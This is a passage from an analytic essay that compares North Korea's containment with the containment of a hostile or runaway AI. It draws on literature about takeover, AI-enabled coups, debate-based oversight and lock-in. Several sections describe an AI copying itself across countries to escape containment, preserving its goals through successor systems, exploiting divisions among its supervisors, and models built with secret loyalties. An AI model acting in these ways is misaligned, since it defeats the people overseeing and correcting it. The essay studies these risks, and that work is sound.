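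North Korea's history only partly supports the idea that coalitions check uncontrolled states. A large coalition fought it in 1950, but China fought on its side, and Russia has recently paid for its shells and soldiers. Some AI systems, or the people who own them, might likewise find a hostile AI system useful.

### The pessimistic reading

If the harm a hostile agent can do depends on its relative power, the North Korean case offers no reassurance about an agent that is stronger than everyone else. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that human-level AI will quickly lead to systems that surpass people economically, scientifically and militarily. North Korea had a stronger army than South Korea in 1950, but it has never surpassed the United States in any of these ways.

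Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) that people could not count on making a deal with such systems either, because negotiation relies on a balance of power. A predator would starve if it wiped out its prey, but an invasive species can easily wipe out a competitor. They think AI is more like the invasive species, because developers design it to do what people do.

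Even successful containment left about 26 million North Koreans with no way to remove or restrain their government. A world that contained a hostile AI in the same way might be safe for most people but terrible for those living under the AI, an outcome compatible with Barak's word "survive".

The chance to disarm North Korea with less danger also passed. A strike in 1994 could already have led to a terrible war, but the North then had at most a bomb or two. Kim has since committed himself to making the country's status as a nuclear power "absolutely irreversible", according to NCAFP (2026), an American foreign policy group.

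*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments could lose their ability to restrain AI in a similar way. An international agreement to limit AI would probably work only if states believed that others would detect violations and punish them, in extreme cases by force. Leaders might not be willing to use force, but the paper argues that those worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. The events of 1994 cast some doubt on this, because Clinton's government was worried enough to prepare a strike and still preferred a deal.

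*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues more confidently that states would act. It predicts that rivals will disable any AI project that threatens to leave them far behind, and calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Rivals might show more resolve than North Korea's enemies did, because a superintelligence could threaten a superpower's own survival, whereas the North's first bombs mainly threatened the South, and because secret sabotage of a data centre might not start a war. But the target would probably belong to a great power with a large nuclear arsenal, which would make an open attack much harder to contemplate than a strike on Yongbyon was.

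### Whether the conditions of containment would hold

Several things kept North Korea within bounds, and AI might lack some of them.

| Condition | How it limited North Korea |
|---|---|
| Inferior power | Its yearly income is smaller than South Korea's defence budget |
| Slow growth | It took 20 years to get from its first nuclear test to about 60 warheads |
| Human labour | It relies on officials, guards and soldiers, who take bribes and sometimes flee |
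| Patrons | It depends on China for nearly all its official trade |
| Mortal leaders | Two rulers have died, and each succession could have gone wrong |
| Fixed territory | Its enemies know where it is and can watch it from space |

**Inferior power** is the condition that matters most. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* explains why large organisations do not outclass people in every way. Boeing's engineers can together design a far better airliner than any one of them could, but a company the size of Microsoft playing the board game Go in 2010 would probably have done little better than its strongest employee. A company thinks no faster than its staff, and it faces governments, rivals and customers who are just as quick and clever and can punish its managers personally.

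The same limits apply to states, and probably more strongly to North Korea than to most. An official who thinks Kim is making a mistake has good reason to keep quiet, so the state makes poor use of the intelligence it has.

Arbital contrasts companies with a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that cares only about making as many paperclips as possible. Such an AI might think much faster than people, improve its own design and run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly. Even tobacco companies consist of people who would object to being turned into paperclips, while the AI contains no such people. Arbital acknowledges that some of the AI's advantages depend on how much it gains from improving itself. If those gains came slowly, the comparison with states could be a fair guide for some time before it failed.

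North Korea has also deterred a far stronger enemy, which suggests that people might deter a superior AI by threatening the chips and power stations it runs on. This would work only while the AI still needed that infrastructure and could not disarm people first. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites claims that a state with sole possession of powerful AI might be able to undermine even nuclear deterrence.

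**Growth** could be much faster for AI. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that a small early lead may compound into a much larger one. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power, Forethought expects future systems to do a month's or a year's worth of thinking in a day. Arbital gives the example of a project two months ahead of its nearest rival. At Forethought's speeds, that lead would amount to five to 60 years of thinking. South Korea and the United States, by contrast, had decades to adapt to the North's nuclear programme.

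However, thinking is not the same as power, because experiments, mines and factories take time no matter how fast the planner thinks. This is one reason Millidge's slower picture is plausible. But some dangerous work, such as hacking, needs little besides computers.

Dependence on human labour limits AI for now, because people build its chips, run its power stations and repair its machines. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, and that mass production could bring this below $1. It adds that robots would have to improve significantly to match people at every task. If they do, AI's dependence on human labour could end within the careers of people working today.

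Patrons have done little to restrain Kim, because China fears what would follow if it cut him off. Companies and governments that profit from an AI system would be its patrons and could end up in China's position. Once hospitals, banks and armies relied on the system, switching it off might seem worse than tolerating its misbehaviour.

The deaths of two leaders gave outsiders reason to hope for change in North Korea, but an AI need not die, because its owner can copy it to new hardware before the old hardware fails. However, developers often replace their AI systems, and a system trying to preserve its goals would have to make sure that its successors shared them. That may be difficult even for a very capable AI, since people have not solved the same problem.

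Territory restrains AI less than it restrains a state. The largest AI systems need big data centres, which enemies can find and bomb. But software can move, unlike the nuclear complex at Yongbyon, and an AI that had copied itself to computers in many countries would be hard to contain.

The conditions for checking an AI look reasonably good if it is roughly as capable as its rivals and still needs people, but poor if it has surpassed its rivals and no longer needs people. North Korea is therefore better evidence about the early years of advanced AI than about what might follow.

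### Keeping AI systems in balance

Bowkis suggests controlling powerful AI with other powerful AI, since people have mostly controlled powerful organisations with other powerful organisations. In one method, called debate, two equally capable AI models argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly, so each model does best by being honest. Bowkis warns that the models might become too clever for a human to judge.

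A balance can also fail because the stronger parties compete for the weaker one's favour. The Soviet Union and China made Kim Il Sung back down in 1956 by acting together, but lost much of their influence over him once they became rivals. GZERO Media's *How the world learned to stop worrying and love North Korea’s bombs* describes Kim Jong Un using competition between China and Russia to get both to accept his nuclear weapons in practice. An AI with several supervisors, human or artificial, could look for similar divisions among them.

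Keeping AI developers evenly matched also has a drawback. *Could a company overpower nations?*, a post on the EA Forum, considers keeping several companies at the same level so that none can overpower a government, but points out that a tighter race leaves less time to make the systems safe. Barak accepts that there are trade-offs. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), he worries about measures that would reduce competition among AI providers or reserve advanced AI for a select few. He thinks a future controlled by AI or a small unelected group would be bad even if people were materially well off.

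CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* argues that there is also no predictable balance between AI firms and the American state, citing the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. By comparison, Korea's neighbours have had since 1953 to learn what each side will tolerate.

### Whether North Korea is really out of control

A basic problem with comparing North Korea to a runaway AI is that North Korea, as far as outsiders can tell, does what Kim Jong Un orders, while a runaway AI would obey nobody. North Korea's citizens and other states cannot control it, but it more closely resembles a powerful AI that reliably obeys one person.

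North Korea probably makes a runaway AI look easier to deter than it would be. Kim is a human being who wants to stay alive and in power, so his enemies have a good idea of what to threaten. An AI might not mind losing one data centre if copies of it were running elsewhere, and people might not know what it did care about.

An optimist can fairly reply that it makes little difference to people in Seoul whether the missiles obey one man or nobody, and that containment depends on the agent being weaker than its opponents and wanting something they can take away. This reply supports Barak's point about relative power, but not the rest of the comparison. The purges, the famine and the successions are evidence about how one family kept millions of people obedient, which has little bearing on an AI that has escaped everyone's control.

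The North Korean case is much more relevant to people who use AI to take or keep power. Better alignment would not necessarily remove this danger. Forethought points out that if engineers learn to align AI, they could align it to a few people instead of to the good of society.

### Rulers who no longer need other people

Forethought's report starts from the observation that "even dictators rely on others to maintain their power". Soldiers, officials and workers can all refuse to cooperate, which spreads power through society. Advanced AI could remove this limit in three ways:

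- A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into one generation of systems and have it pass them on to the next, until armies used systems that were secretly loyal to him.
- A few people could keep for themselves the systems that are best at designing weapons, hacking and planning.

A plotter would not need to automate a whole army, since a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening.

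North Korea gives some idea of how useful loyal machines would be to a dictator. The Kims give gifts to the elite, run rival security agencies and tolerate a badly coordinated army because they rely on people who might betray them. A ruler with obedient machines could have an army that was both loyal and effective, without having to reward it with gifts such as flats in Pyongyang.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how states could stop needing their citizens without anyone planning a coup. Governments now depend on citizens for taxes, military service and everyday compliance, so they have a reason to educate and listen to them. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, that reason would weaken, as it has in "rentier states" that live on oil income. Police and soldiers can refuse orders or let a hated government fall, but automated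 forces might do neither. Competition between states would push each of them to automate anyway.

Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states need human agents to staff their security services, and write that societies which failed to support basic human needs have eventually collapsed. North Korea is an awkward case for the second claim because its government let several hundred thousand people starve and stayed in power. A state's dependence on its people can therefore protect them much less than Kulveit and colleagues suggest.

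North Koreans still had some protection from markets that the government tolerated and guards who took bribes. An automated guard would not take bribes. Kulveit and colleagues list less corruption among the attractions of AI government, but less corruption could remove one of the few protections North Koreans have had.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises their scenario for assuming, as similar accounts do, that AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. That assumption is open to doubt because chips and data centres need stable economies and governments to pay for them, and AI's progress might slow if it seriously damaged those. A state that neglects its people can also fall behind, as North Korea did, though Kulveit and colleagues would answer that it fell behind because it needed human workers.

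In *The Front-Running Catastrophe*, a February 2026 EA Forum post, Edson Reistad argues that stable totalitarianism might arrive before any AI catastrophe. He treats North Korea's deterrent as a model for lasting tyranny. On this view, a tyrant can stay in power by making himself too dangerous to attack, without having to conquer the world.

Reistad's model covers only half of what a tyrant needs to stay in power. A deterrent keeps out foreign armies, but it cannot stop a coup or an uprising. Loyal AI could help prevent both by replacing generals and monitoring the population. The deterrent might not last, however, if another state gained much better AI and could find or disable the tyrant's missiles. The combination would be most durable if no state were far ahead in AI, which is also what optimists hope for.

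Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent suppliers, that outsiders audit systems for secret loyalties, and that no single person direct enough military AI to stage a coup. The Kims divide their own forces in much the same way, though they do it to protect the ruler from everyone else. Their long success suggests that dividing forces works. But the Kims can enforce the divisions because they are in charge. Forethought wants to restrain the people in charge, and it admits that a powerful leader could remove many of its safeguards.

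### How long such rule could last

The fullest discussion of whether AI could make a regime permanent is a 2022 report on artificial general intelligence and lock-in by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They treat this as a technical problem. A ruler would first need to record his goals in a form that does not decay, which digital storage with error correction allows. He would then need AI systems that understood those goals and acted on them. If one system began to drift from the goals, the others could compare it with a stored copy and restore it. Finally, the regime would need enough economic and military power to stop anyone from disrupting it. They argue that a regime that met these conditions could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps far longer.

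Each heir in the Kim family has had to interpret what his father wanted, and Kim Jong Un has dropped the goal of reunifying Korea, which his grandfather went to war for. An AI that held a dead founder's instructions and commanded the army would leave the founder's heirs much less choice.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in would be possible, but that does not make it likely. Holden Karnofsky, whose essays on "the most important century" rely partly on the idea, calls it a weak point in his argument and describes his main treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy" (*Weak point in "most important century"*).

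*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* is cautiously optimistic that a ruler with near-perfect power and knowledge might improve, because people tend to become better in good circumstances and these are the best circumstances there are. Three generations of Kims have had almost unlimited power over their subjects and have not become noticeably kinder. This is only modest evidence against the idea, because they have always had enemies to fear and have never had anything like perfect knowledge.

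A more reassuring reply is that lock-in requires a dominance that North Korea never had. Much of what has threatened the Kims came from abroad, including smuggled films, the loss of Soviet aid and the example of a richer South Korea. A state surrounded by others cannot fully control what its people learn, where they flee to or how fast its rivals advance. As long as other countries remain independent, even a ruler with loyal AI would have to keep up with them.

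The outside world has also helped the regime survive, however. The threat of war has helped the Kims justify their army and their demand for obedience, and foreign patrons have kept them supplied. Outside forces are probably still the main source of instability for the regime, but they have not brought it down in 78 years.

### Two estimates of stable totalitarianism

Bryan Caplan puts the overall chance of a lasting totalitarian world government at 5%, but his estimate depends heavily on whether there is an outside world. It is 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and 25% if only one country remains. These numbers imply that he thought the chance of a single world government was at most 20%, since 25% of anything higher would exceed his total of 5%.

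80,000 Hours, which quotes Caplan's figures, gives a much lower estimate of its own.

| | 80,000 Hours | Caplan |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | About 0.3% | 5% |
| What has to happen | Someone gains a decisive advantage over rivals and entrenches their rule | A totalitarian world government emerges and lasts at least 1,000 years |
| When it has to begin | Within roughly the next century | Within the next 1,000 years |

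The different periods explain most of the gap. If Caplan's risk were spread evenly over ten centuries, it would be about 0.5% per century, which is close to the 80,000 Hours figure, but it may not be spread evenly. Caplan published his estimate in 2008 and singled out one technology, genetic screening for personality, which he thought would raise the risk to 10% if governments regulated it extensively.

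80,000 Hours estimates the chance of permanent rule by multiplying three guesses: a 25% chance that technology makes it possible, a 25% chance that someone then tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. A reader convinced by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman might raise the first guess to 90%, which would increase the result from about 0.3% to about 1.1%. The last guess is low partly because 80,000 Hours expects other countries to resist the attempt, but North Korea's experience suggests that some of them would help it.

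Neither estimate properly covers a permanent version of North Korea. Caplan counts only a world government. 80,000 Hours mentions that a dictator might use AI to entrench himself in one large country, but the last step of its calculation requires a decisive advantage over rivals. The Kims have lasted 78 years without one. A dictator who only wanted to keep his own country would have a much easier task than one who had to defeat everyone else. If his chance of success were 50% instead of 5%, and the other two guesses stayed the same, the total would be about 3%.
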